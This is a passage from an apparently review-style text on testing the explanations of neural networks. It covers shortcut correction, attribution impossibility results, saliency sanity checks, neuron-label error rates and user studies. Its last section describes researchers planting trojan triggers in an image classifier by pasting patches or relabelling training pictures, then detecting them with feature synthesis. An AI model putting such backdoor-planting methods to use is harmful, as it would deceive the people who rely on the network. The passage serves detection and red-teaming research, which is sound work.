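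The sliders usually made the concept values more accurate, but the model's answers mostly stayed as accurate as before or got worse, except with the inaccurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models relied on different concepts from the ones people thought important. People also often moved a slider just to see what would happen, which may be another reason. The team classed 160 of the 243 changes in the blackjack study as exploratory or uncertain, not as clear corrections of an error. Such changes may be a good way to learn about a model, but they differ from what Koh and colleagues simulated. Blackjack players also showed a sign of overreliance, agreeing with the model more often after using the sliders without a significant gain in accuracy.

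### Training on corrected reasons

A slider has to be moved again for every patient, so if a network repeatedly uses the same shortcut, it makes more sense to train it not to. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a method in which a person marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for responding to them.

The person's marks form a mask, A, with one entry for each feature of each training example. Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j should be irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. For a photograph, the features are the values of its pixels. Training then minimises

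L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for example n, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to that class. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The middle term, which is new, contains the input gradient, which measures how much the network's log probabilities would change if feature j changed slightly. For a feature the person has not marked, Aₙⱼ is 0 and the term vanishes. For a marked feature with a gradient of 0.2, and with λ₁ at 1,000 as in most of the experiments, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.2² = 40. The network can reduce this penalty only by becoming less sensitive to that feature for that example.

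To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The ordinary network learned to use the square, and classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network reached 96% on digits without squares. When the mask covered the squares, test accuracy returned to about that level.

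A second test combined measurements of breast tumours with measurements of iris flowers, matched so that the flower measurements also predicted the diagnosis. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the team removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with those measurements masked had nearly the same accuracy whether or not the test data included them.

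Choosing λ₁ is difficult because engineers normally choose such settings by accuracy on held-out examples, which may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large.

The mask can only mark a feature as irrelevant. With the pneumonia records, masking asthma would have made the network ignore it, which is safer than treating asthma as protective but still wrong. Ross and colleagues suggest that a future version could let experts specify the direction of an effect. In images, single pixels rarely mean anything, so someone has to outline the irrelevant region in many pictures. In an easy artificial task, though, masks for 50 examples (about 0.2% of the data) were enough to change which rule the network learned, as long as every round of training included some of them.

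Explanatory interactive learning, an approach from around 2020, turns this into a repeated exchange. The network gives an answer and an explanation, the person flags the reason if it is wrong, and the network retrains with that correction. This lets the person focus on reasons the network actually uses instead of trying to imagine every possible shortcut beforehand. But they can correct only what the explanation shows, so the method depends on the explanation being faithful.

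### Interfaces for direct correction

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, built such an exchange for image classifiers. Their system, DeepFuse, is meant for networks that rely on an object's surroundings, for example by classifying people with snowboards as men. It collects pictures in which the saliency map overlaps with these surroundings and proposes a boundary that excludes them. An engineer confirms or changes the boundary. DeepFuse then trains the network to reduce both wrong answers and saliency outside the approved areas.

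Twelve experienced engineers used DeepFuse over two days to improve a network that classified people by gender. All of them produced a more accurate network with more reasonable saliency maps than the best existing techniques did. Training directly rewarded better maps, so they are weak evidence that the networks' reasoning improved. Higher accuracy is stronger evidence, but mainly if the test pictures include enough exceptions to common gender associations, such as women with snowboards.

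*Human in the Latent Loop* (HILL; Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) lets people change how a network arranges its examples instead of marking parts of a picture. It displays the activations of a middle layer as a scatter plot, with one dot per example and one colour per class. During pauses in training, users can drag single dots or whole classes to new places. The software records where the class centres should be, how tightly each class should cluster and how far apart the classes should lie. Further training gives equal weight to matching this arrangement and answering correctly.

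Fourteen people tried it on a network for small photographs and on another that recognised physical activities from wearable sensors. The best result on the photographs was a gain of 1.6 percentage points, to 87.3% accuracy, and the best on the sensor data was a gain of about 2.2 points, to 75%. Even the worst participants did better than ordinary training, according to Geissler and colleagues. However, the gains may be smaller on new data, because participants could adjust their strategy after seeing the validation results each round, and the reported accuracies come from the same validation data.

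It is also unclear how much human knowledge contributed. Most participants pulled dots towards the centre of their class or moved classes further apart, which software could do without any information about what the classes depict. Some did use knowledge of the classes, for instance by placing animals on one side and vehicles on the other. Geissler and colleagues warn that such arrangements can impose a user's assumptions on the network. The plot also doesn't show why two examples lie close together, so a user who tidies it may reinforce a shortcut. If all the pictures of aeroplanes have blue skies, for example, the network may be grouping them by the sky rather than the aeroplane.

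### When the explanation improves but the shortcut remains

The main objection to training on explanations is that a network may learn to produce approved explanations while still using the shortcut. Ross and colleagues expect correcting an explanation to correct the behaviour if explanations describe the behaviour faithfully. But any change that makes the explanation look right lowers the training penalty, even if it makes the explanation less faithful.

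The grey squares show how this could happen. In the training pictures they have only ten shades, 25 steps apart on a scale from 0 to 255. A network's response to the shade could be flat around each of these ten shades and rise steeply between them. A tiny change in shade would then not change its output on any training picture. The input gradient and the penalty would both be zero, but the network could still read the digit from the square. A network might also get the same information from somewhere the person has not masked. If she masks the label that a hospital prints on its X-rays, the network may recognise the hospital by the contrast of its images instead.

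A new saliency map cannot show whether this has happened. A better test changes the shortcut, leaves the proper evidence alone, and checks the network's answers. The digit experiment did this by randomizing the shades of the squares in the test pictures. A staircase network would have kept using the squares and failed on those pictures, so the recovered accuracy shows that the trained network was not doing this. Removing the flower measurements tested the tumour network in the same way.

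Koh and colleagues used a similar test on concept bottleneck models. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so a cuckoo previously shown on a forest path might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network got 62.7% of these birds wrong and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. The bottleneck made the model less dependent on backgrounds, probably because many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appears against many backgrounds. But the bottleneck model's error was still far above its 19.9% on ordinary photographs, and its concept predictions had also become less accurate. The digits without fours and fives provide a corresponding test for leakage, since a model that answers well from irrelevant concepts must be using information beyond what their names describe.

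Each of these tests requires someone to suspect a particular shortcut. When nobody knows what to mask, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks, each penalized for using the features the earlier ones relied on most. An expert then compares the networks and chooses the one that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits with grey squares, the second network stopped relying on the squares, even though nobody had marked them. But the explanations can mislead the expert in the same way as before, so she would also need to test the networks on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital, where the shortcut is less likely to work.

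## Proofs and measurements of whether an explanation matches the network

Training can improve a network's saliency maps without removing an unwanted shortcut. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with what the network does. Researchers have proved limits on what some explanations can reveal, and have measured how often particular saliency maps and neuron labels mislead.

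### Questions that feature attributions cannot answer

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to an output. When the features are pixels, people usually display the numbers as a saliency map. Many attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, which may be one reference input, such as an all-black image, or a set of examples. Integrated Gradients, for instance, adds up the network's gradients along a straight line from the reference input to the actual one. SHAP, another common method, averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

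Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that both methods can fail at simple questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's credit score. Their proof covers every method that is complete and linear. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline:

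φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

In a linear attribution method, if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

An attribution can satisfy completeness without showing how a small change in the input would affect the output. Suppose a credit score depends only on income. The baseline is an income of zero, which scores 0, and the applicant earns €30,000 and scores 60. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income at 60 − 0 = 60, however the score changes between those two incomes. In one model, the score rises steadily to 60 and keeps rising. In another, it climbs to 80 at €20,000 and then falls, passing 60 at €30,000. A small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second, but the attribution is 60 in both. If the score instead starts at 60, drops to 20 and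 is climbing back through 60 at €30,000, income gets an attribution of zero, although a small raise would make a real difference to the score.

The theorem requires the baseline to include values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about, such as the income of zero here. It also requires a family of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant's income with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

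Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone whether the score is rising or falling at this income. Let specificity be the chance that she correctly recognises a rising score, and sensitivity the chance that she correctly recognises a falling one, each measured on the model where she does worst. Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result.

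A guarantee for the worst possible model is a demanding standard, and training might rarely produce such models, so the analysis also covers averages over models. One example is the family of curves f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. When a = 1, the curve rises at that point. But if the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is −0.75, which wrongly suggests that increasing x lowers the output. With this baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign for about 31% of the curves.

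Bilodeau and colleagues put the share of curves of this type with the wrong sign between 25% and 50%. That range holds if the baseline averages zero, but their stated condition also allows a baseline consisting only of the value 0.8, which is so close to the input that the sign would be wrong for only about 2% of the curves with x². A well-chosen baseline can therefore make wrong signs much less common, but a user would have to know something about the model to choose it.

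They also tested trained networks on eight public datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, up or down, to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. They then tried to infer both from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two related methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results may be partly due to treating single pixels as features, since people normally read a saliency map by region.

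Bilodeau and colleagues warn that such mistakes could affect medical research. They cite an analysis of cancer trials that took near-zero attributions to mean that an entry criterion had no effect on survival. The warning is reasonable, but the theorem fits this example only loosely because it is about features that can take many values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it.

### What remains possible

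The theorem doesn't rule out all attributions. For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. But users often ask about larger changes, and the gradient can miss their effects, as it would in a network that responds to grey squares in steps.

A more dependable way to answer a specific question is to change the feature repeatedly and run the network each time. This is what an expert does when she lowers a loan applicant's debts to see whether the score improves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one feature this never raises a false alarm, and that n random tries detect a real effect with a probability of

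1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in the output that matters, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give a 92% chance of detecting an effect. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the team needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of real effects. A photograph has far more than ten pixels, so someone first has to suspect a particular region. The calculation also assumes that L is known, which may be hard to establish for a large network.

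Even a faithful attribution may describe only one of many equally accurate networks. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no complete ranking of them (one that orders every pair) can be both faithful and stable. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, that equally good models can rely on different features.

Suppose applicants with higher incomes nearly always pay higher rents. A bank trains its network twice, and the first version relies more on income while the second relies more on rent. A faithful ranking puts income first for the first version and rent first for the second, so it can't be stable without becoming unfaithful to one of them. The only alternative is to leave the two features unranked. An American bank that retrains its network could therefore send two identical applicants different main reasons for refusing them, each accurate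 for the version that made the decision.

### Randomising the network

A saliency map is supposed to depend on what a network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and checking whether the maps changed. In one test, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked down to the input. In a second, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone.

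The linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has gradient (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient must change when the weights do. If a method gives almost the same explanation for a trained network and one with random weights, that explanation can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation works like the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the network. It failed because its maps did not change, however much of the network the team randomised. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, failed in the same way. The maps from Guided Backpropagation also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained network.

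The results for Integrated Gradients depended on how the team compared the maps. A bird was still recognisable in the map after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions had changed almost immediately. Someone who looked only at which pixels were bright could miss the sign changes.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but could only guess on new ones. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and an observer might have found them convincing.

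The test pictures may be part of the problem. When a picture shows a single digit on a blank background, almost any map will highlight the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object and trained separate networks to recognise different objects in them, so that a map had to show which object determined the answer. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The original failure therefore does not show that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network in every task.

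*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomised weights. This agrees with the original result for the plain gradient, though some measurements also depended on how the researchers chose the random weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a good explanation should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

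(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low. The test rewards low similarity, so pure noise gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. In networks where connections skip over layers, the outputs before and after randomising one layer can be closely related. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same. But this doesn't explain why the maps from Guided Backpropagation were unchanged even after Adebayo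 and colleagues randomised every layer.

In another test, Binder and colleagues blurred parts of each picture in the order of importance each method gave them and measured how this affected the output. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of what the randomisation test suggests. However, a partly blurred picture differs from the pictures the network was trained on, and that difference alone may affect the output. Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because noise passes too. A failure is more informative, provided the picture contains something else that the map could have highlighted.

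### How often a neuron label is wrong

A neuron label can fit most of the pictures that illustrate it and still often be wrong for new pictures. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured this in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, using labels that Dalal and colleagues had produced by concept induction for a scene-recognition network. For each label that passed the 80% rule, they compared how often the neuron fired on Google pictures of the labelled concept with how often it fired on all other pictures.

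Neuron 62, for example, is labeled "buffet". It fired on 83.6% of buffet pictures and 32.7% of other pictures. Counting only activations above 20% of the neuron's maximum reduced the rate for other pictures to 12.4%, and raising the threshold to 60% reduced it to 0.8%.

The team calls the rate for other pictures the label's error margin. They take it to mean that when neuron 62 reaches 20% of its maximum, it has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This confuses two different probabilities. The error margin is the chance that the neuron fires when there is no buffet. A user who sees it fire needs the chance that there is no buffet, which also depends on how common buffets are. If p is the share of pictures that show one, then

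P(buffet | neuron fires) = 0.836p ÷ [0.836p + 0.327(1 − p)]

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 pictures show a buffet. The neuron fires on about 84 of them and on about 294 of the other 900, so only 84 of its 378 detections, or about 22%, are correct. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, the share falls to about 2.5%. The error margin of 32.7% would equal the chance that a detection is wrong only if about 45% of all pictures showed a buffet.

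A stricter threshold improves the odds, but not enough to support the claim about 12.4%. The neuron fires at all on only 83.6% of buffet pictures, so it can't reach 20% of its maximum on more than that. If one picture in ten shows a buffet, at least 57% of the detections would therefore be wrong.

### Testing the error margins on new pictures

Dalal and colleagues checked their error margins on 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, the collection of scenes also used to train the network. The existing lists of objects were incomplete, so crowd workers selected every label that applied to each picture. Five people labeled each batch of 30 pictures.

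The team expected the neurons to fire on unrelated pictures no more often than they had with Google Images. They tested 33 labels, using a Mann-Whitney test to compare the activations from the two collections. At thresholds of 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the maximum activation, they counted 13, 15, 21 and 23 labels as confirmed. "Buffet" was not confirmed at any threshold. Its neuron fired on 40.1% of the scene pictures without a buffet, compared with 32.7% of those from Google, and the rate for scene pictures was also higher at every other threshold.

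A confirmed label did not always have a lower error rate on scene pictures than on Google pictures. At the 40% threshold, the "cross_walk" neuron fired on 1.5% of unrelated Google pictures and 9.8% of unrelated scene pictures, but the team still confirmed the label. The same happened with 11 of the 23 labels confirmed at the highest threshold. "Road" was not confirmed at the lowest threshold even though its rate fell from 44.6% to 8.5%. These mismatches probably occur because ranking activations and counting how many exceed a threshold can produce different results.

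The team then tested the combined results and found a statistically significant fall in error rates (p < 0.000001). However, they included only labels they had already confirmed, which makes a favourable result more likely. Even then, the separate test at the highest threshold gave p = 0.058, above the usual limit of 0.05, although the main text reports it as below 0.05.

Of the 33 labels, 28 had a lower error rate on the scene pictures than on the Google pictures at the lowest threshold, but only 15 did at the highest. The Google figures were therefore mostly a cautious estimate of how often a neuron fires at all on unrelated pictures, but a less dependable estimate of how often it fires strongly.

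### Combining neurons

Several neurons may respond to the same concept, so one remedy is to require all of them to fire together. Four neurons in this network have labels related to "skyscraper". The middle columns of the table give the rates that Dalal and colleagues measured with Google Images. The last column gives the result of the same calculation as for the buffet neuron.

| Neurons that must all fire | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures | Chance of a skyscraper if one picture in ten shows one |
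|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 17% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 23% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 27% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 41% |

Using all four neurons more than doubles the chance that a detection is right, but misses about one skyscraper in five. The gain would be larger if the neurons' errors were independent. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 would then fire together on about 20% of the other pictures, instead of the observed 29.1%. They evidently tend to respond to the same wrong pictures, perhaps because many of these show other tall buildings.

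The four neurons did better on the scene pictures, firing together on only 3.0% of those without a skyscraper. If they still recognise 80.6% of skyscrapers, a detection would be right about 75% of the time when one picture in ten shows a skyscraper, and about 21% of the time when one in a hundred does. A user would therefore need to know roughly how common the concept is in her own pictures before relying on even a good combination of neurons.

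### Rejecting labels that fail

Some neurons may have no clear meaning, in which case any label would be misleading. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, try to filter these out before naming anything. They keep a neuron only if its activation near the top of its range, at the 99th percentile, is at least ten times its median activation. Software groups the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly and proposes two concepts for each group. An image generator then draws new pictures of each concept, and the team measures how many of them activate the neuron:

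activation rate = generated pictures above the neuron's threshold ÷ all generated pictures

The threshold is the level that only 1% of the original photographs exceed. For one neuron, the label "Curly Dense Coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and the label "Small Round Beards" had a rate of 0.26, so the team kept the first and rejected the second.

On a network trained with ImageNet photographs, the average rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best existing method. But Ji and colleagues calculate the average after discarding every label below the initial average, which raises it, and they do not make clear whether they did the same with the other methods' labels. Without the verification step, their method reached 72.9%, which is still an improvement, though some of it may also come from leaving out the neurons that are hardest to label.

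Generated pictures may also make a label look better than it is. The neuron exceeds its threshold for only 1% of the original photographs. If 5% of those photographs show an animal with a curly coat, the neuron can respond to at most a fifth of the curly-coat photographs, even though it responds to 98% of the generated pictures. Perhaps the image generator draws unusually typical curly coats. The generator can also have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of picture. For a network trained on aerial photographs, the generated pictures looked quite different from real ones, and the average rate fell to 75.5%. Anyone verifying labels for a network that reads X-rays would first have to check that the generator draws realistic X-rays.

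Ji and colleagues also switched off individual neurons to see whether they affect the output. Switching off a neuron that responds to cats' eyes reduced accuracy mainly for cats and related animals, but they show this in detail for only one neuron.

### Scores for learned features

Researchers also label features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that finds these patterns. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to one concept that a person can name.

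In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) examined whether this works for images. They adapted the scoring method that OpenAI had used for neurons in GPT-2, using captions instead of passages of text. Software divides each picture into 16 squares and writes a caption for each square. A language model describes the feature from five captioned pictures, then predicts its activations for ten others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

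The team tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. In all of them, the autoencoder reconstructed the original activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation. But the average score for predicting activations from a description never exceeded 0.43, and was only 0.02 in one case. An autoencoder can therefore preserve nearly all the information in a layer without making that information much easier to describe. Some of the scores may be low because short captions leave out many visual details.

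Other common measures of interpretability didn't resolve the question, because only three pairs of them were strongly correlated. Two of those correlations were the opposite of what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. An engineer could easily have chosen an autoencoder by one measure and rejected it by another.

To see whether the score reflects human understanding, Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people to do the language model's task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The model's scores and the people's scores on 14 pictures had a correlation of 0.62. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. The model also did better than the average participant on both features. A high score could therefore mean that a language model can use a description that people would find harder to use.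 The study can't show whether the score would work for the thousands of other features in an autoencoder, because it tested only two, both with obvious subjects.

### Steps that a language model writes down

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which gives people an explanation they can read without maps or neuron labels. Finding out whether the written steps caused the answer requires testing the network's behaviour, as with the applicant's debts. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a model and adds that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. The model lists the symptoms and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. If the diagnosis changes when the doctor omits the colleague's opinion, then that opinion affected the answer even though the written steps didn't mention it.

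A tester can also change one of the model's written steps and let the model continue from there. If she replaces a high temperature with a normal one and the diagnosis stays the same, the diagnosis may not have depended on that step. But the model may also have used the correct temperature from the doctor's description without writing it down. To distinguish these explanations, she would have to change the temperature in the description as well, and repeat the test several times if the model's answers vary between runs.

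## Experiments in which the truth about the model is known

Changing the temperature in a patient's description can show whether a model used it, but not whether a doctor who reads the model's explanation forms a true belief about the model. To measure that, an experimenter has to know the truth in advance. She can record the model's answers and ask people to guess them, or train a fault into the model and ask people to find it. She can then check whether people understood the model correctly, however convincing they found the explanation.

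### Guessing a classifier's mistakes

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether saliency maps help people predict a network's output. They used photographs that an ImageNet classifier had labelled wrongly, because anyone can guess a correct label just by looking at the photograph. Online workers saw each photograph with its correct label and chose the network's wrong answer from five options. The other four were random ImageNet labels, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

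Some workers also saw five saliency maps. Three blacked out all but the 20%, 40% or 50% of the photograph that best preserved the network's output. The other two came from GradCAM and from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of a photograph.

In the first experiment, workers with maps were right 73% of the time and workers without them 81%. However, the two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. A second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with separate groups of workers. Workers with maps were again less accurate, at 63% compared with 73%, and the difference was statistically significant.

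Nearly all of that loss came from 112 photographs in which the network had mistaken an object for something similar. Accuracy on these fell from 84% to 66%. Workers could often find the network's answer by choosing the label that best fit the photograph, because the other four were random and unlikely to fit. Maps don't help with this, and they may distract people from the object as a whole. The experiment may therefore partly measure how well people match pictures with words. Workers would need to know something about the network only if all five labels described things that resembled the object.

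Accuracy also fell, from 59% to 41%, on the 18 photographs where the network seemed to rely on the surroundings, as when it labeled a bathroom with no shower curtain "shower curtain". The maps should have been more useful for these photographs. Accuracy rose slightly when the network had apparently used only part of an object, or had labeled a different object in the photograph, but these gains may be due to chance. Workers with maps always saw all five at once, so a single good map might have worked better.

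### Reading too much into an explanation

People may find it easier to predict a network when the explanation directly shows how its output would change. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, trained a small neural network to score applications for a higher credit limit, using six facts about each applicant. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three explanations of one applicant's score:

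- feature importance: how much each fact raised or lowered the score, as estimated by SHAP
- a counterfactual: the smallest set of changes that would lead to a better score
- response curves: how the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same

All nine participants correctly used the curves to tell whether increasing an input's value would raise the score. The curves plot the network's own outputs for changed inputs, so they leave less to infer than a saliency map. But every participant saw the explanations, so the interviews can't show how much the curves improved people's predictions.

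All nine also used the slope or shape of a curve to judge how much a fact had affected the applicant's present score, but slope and shape do not show this. Suppose a score falls by 10 points for every extra €1,000 of debt, and a woman's debts are exactly average. The curve is steep, but her debts have neither raised nor lowered her score relative to the average applicant's.

Seven people assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four inferred from the feature importances what would happen if a fact changed, for example that raising the value of a fact with a negative contribution would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a similar inference is unreliable.

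Showing people all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the right answer to each question was on the screen. When two explanations happened to agree, some people took this as confirmation that they had read the first one correctly. A chat assistant that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it didn't tell people why their earlier conclusion did not follow.

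Xuan and colleagues then ran an experiment with 316 people. Half of them worked with feature importance and half with response curves. Within each half, the team randomly gave people one of three kinds of help:

- the explanation alone, with a short note on what it shows
- an assistant that also pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question, and why
- an assistant that did this and then showed an explanation that could answer it

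People with an assistant had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without an assistant. Four of these could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Explanation alone | Assistant states the limits | Assistant also shows another explanation |
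|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, but people still got about half of the unanswerable questions wrong with feature importance and about two-thirds wrong with response curves. They did better when the assistant also showed them where to find the answer. Their accuracy on the answerable questions did not fall, as it would have if they had simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often.

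Practice may account for some of the improvement over the explanation alone, because people with an assistant spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. It can't explain the difference between the two assistants, since people spent almost equal time with each. The overall accuracies Xuan and colleagues report for feature importance are four to five points higher in two of the three groups than the separate figures would give, but the groups rank the same either way.

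Misreadings of this kind are probably common outside the laboratory, because people often want to know things an explanation doesn't contain. A language model classified about 77.5% of the questions participants asked the assistants as beyond the scope of the explanation they had been given. An applicant who wants to improve her chances will look for advice in whatever explanation the bank sends her, even if it only describes the decision already made.

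### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a tag that the hospital prints on its images, but she doesn't know this. The team wanted to know whether explanations would help her find out.

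They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding one of three shortcuts to a single class of training pictures: a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to pictures from which it had previously been absent:

shortcut score = pictures that switch to the marked class ÷ pictures the network had assigned to other classes

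A network counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

When a picture contained the tag, the saliency maps of a faulty network usually highlighted it, but the maps of sound networks often did too. The team measured how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 with a faulty network and 0.76 with a sound one, so an engineer who trusted these maps might have rejected the wrong network. Guided Backpropagation matched the tag most closely with faulty networks on all three sets of pictures, but nearly as closely with sound networks on the dog photographs. This is consistent with its resemblance to an edge detector, since a printed tag has sharp edges.

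A map cannot highlight a tag in a picture that has none. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on such pictures and concluded that the maps would not alert the engineer. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is roughly weak by the team's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But the engineer has only one network and would not know that its maps should look different. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unsuspected shortcut and concludes more hopefully, in its title, that some may.

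TCAV detected tags and stripes if someone tested for them and raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. Neither approach reliably detected the blurred background, even when the team knew to look for it.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team had warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Within each group, people saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that had most influenced the network, or no explanation.

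Without a warning, people gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanation and 3 if they saw any of the three kinds. Adebayo and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject it. But SmoothGrad and TCAV did seem to make people slightly suspicious of the faulty network, because people who saw these explanations gave the sound one a median of 4. The influential training pictures did not help people tell the networks apart, since both got a median of 3.

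Among people who were warned, only those with TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, and their median rating of it fell to 2. However, the median for the sound network also fell, from 4 to 3. The warning may simply have made people with TCAV scores more suspicious in general, and medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

### Triggers hidden in an image classifier

A fault may also depend on something that appears in none of the pictures an engineer has. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such faults, known as trojans, in a network trained on ImageNet. Each one makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four of the triggers are small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog". Four others are styles applied to the whole picture,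 such as the texture of jaguar fur. The last four are ordinary objects, such as forks, which the team made a trigger by relabelling some training pictures that contained them as "cicada". They changed about one picture in 1,500 for each object, and the network's accuracy on normal pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They first tested 16 saliency methods on pictures with a trigger pasted in, which an engineer would not have. Even with this advantage, most methods struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

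Feature synthesis doesn't need such a picture. The user picks an answer, such as "cicada", and software creates images that make the network give it. In one of the most successful versions, an image generator learns from the network's responses to produce patches that change the answer to "cicada" when pasted into almost any photograph. If the patches look like forks, a person can guess that forks cause the mistake.

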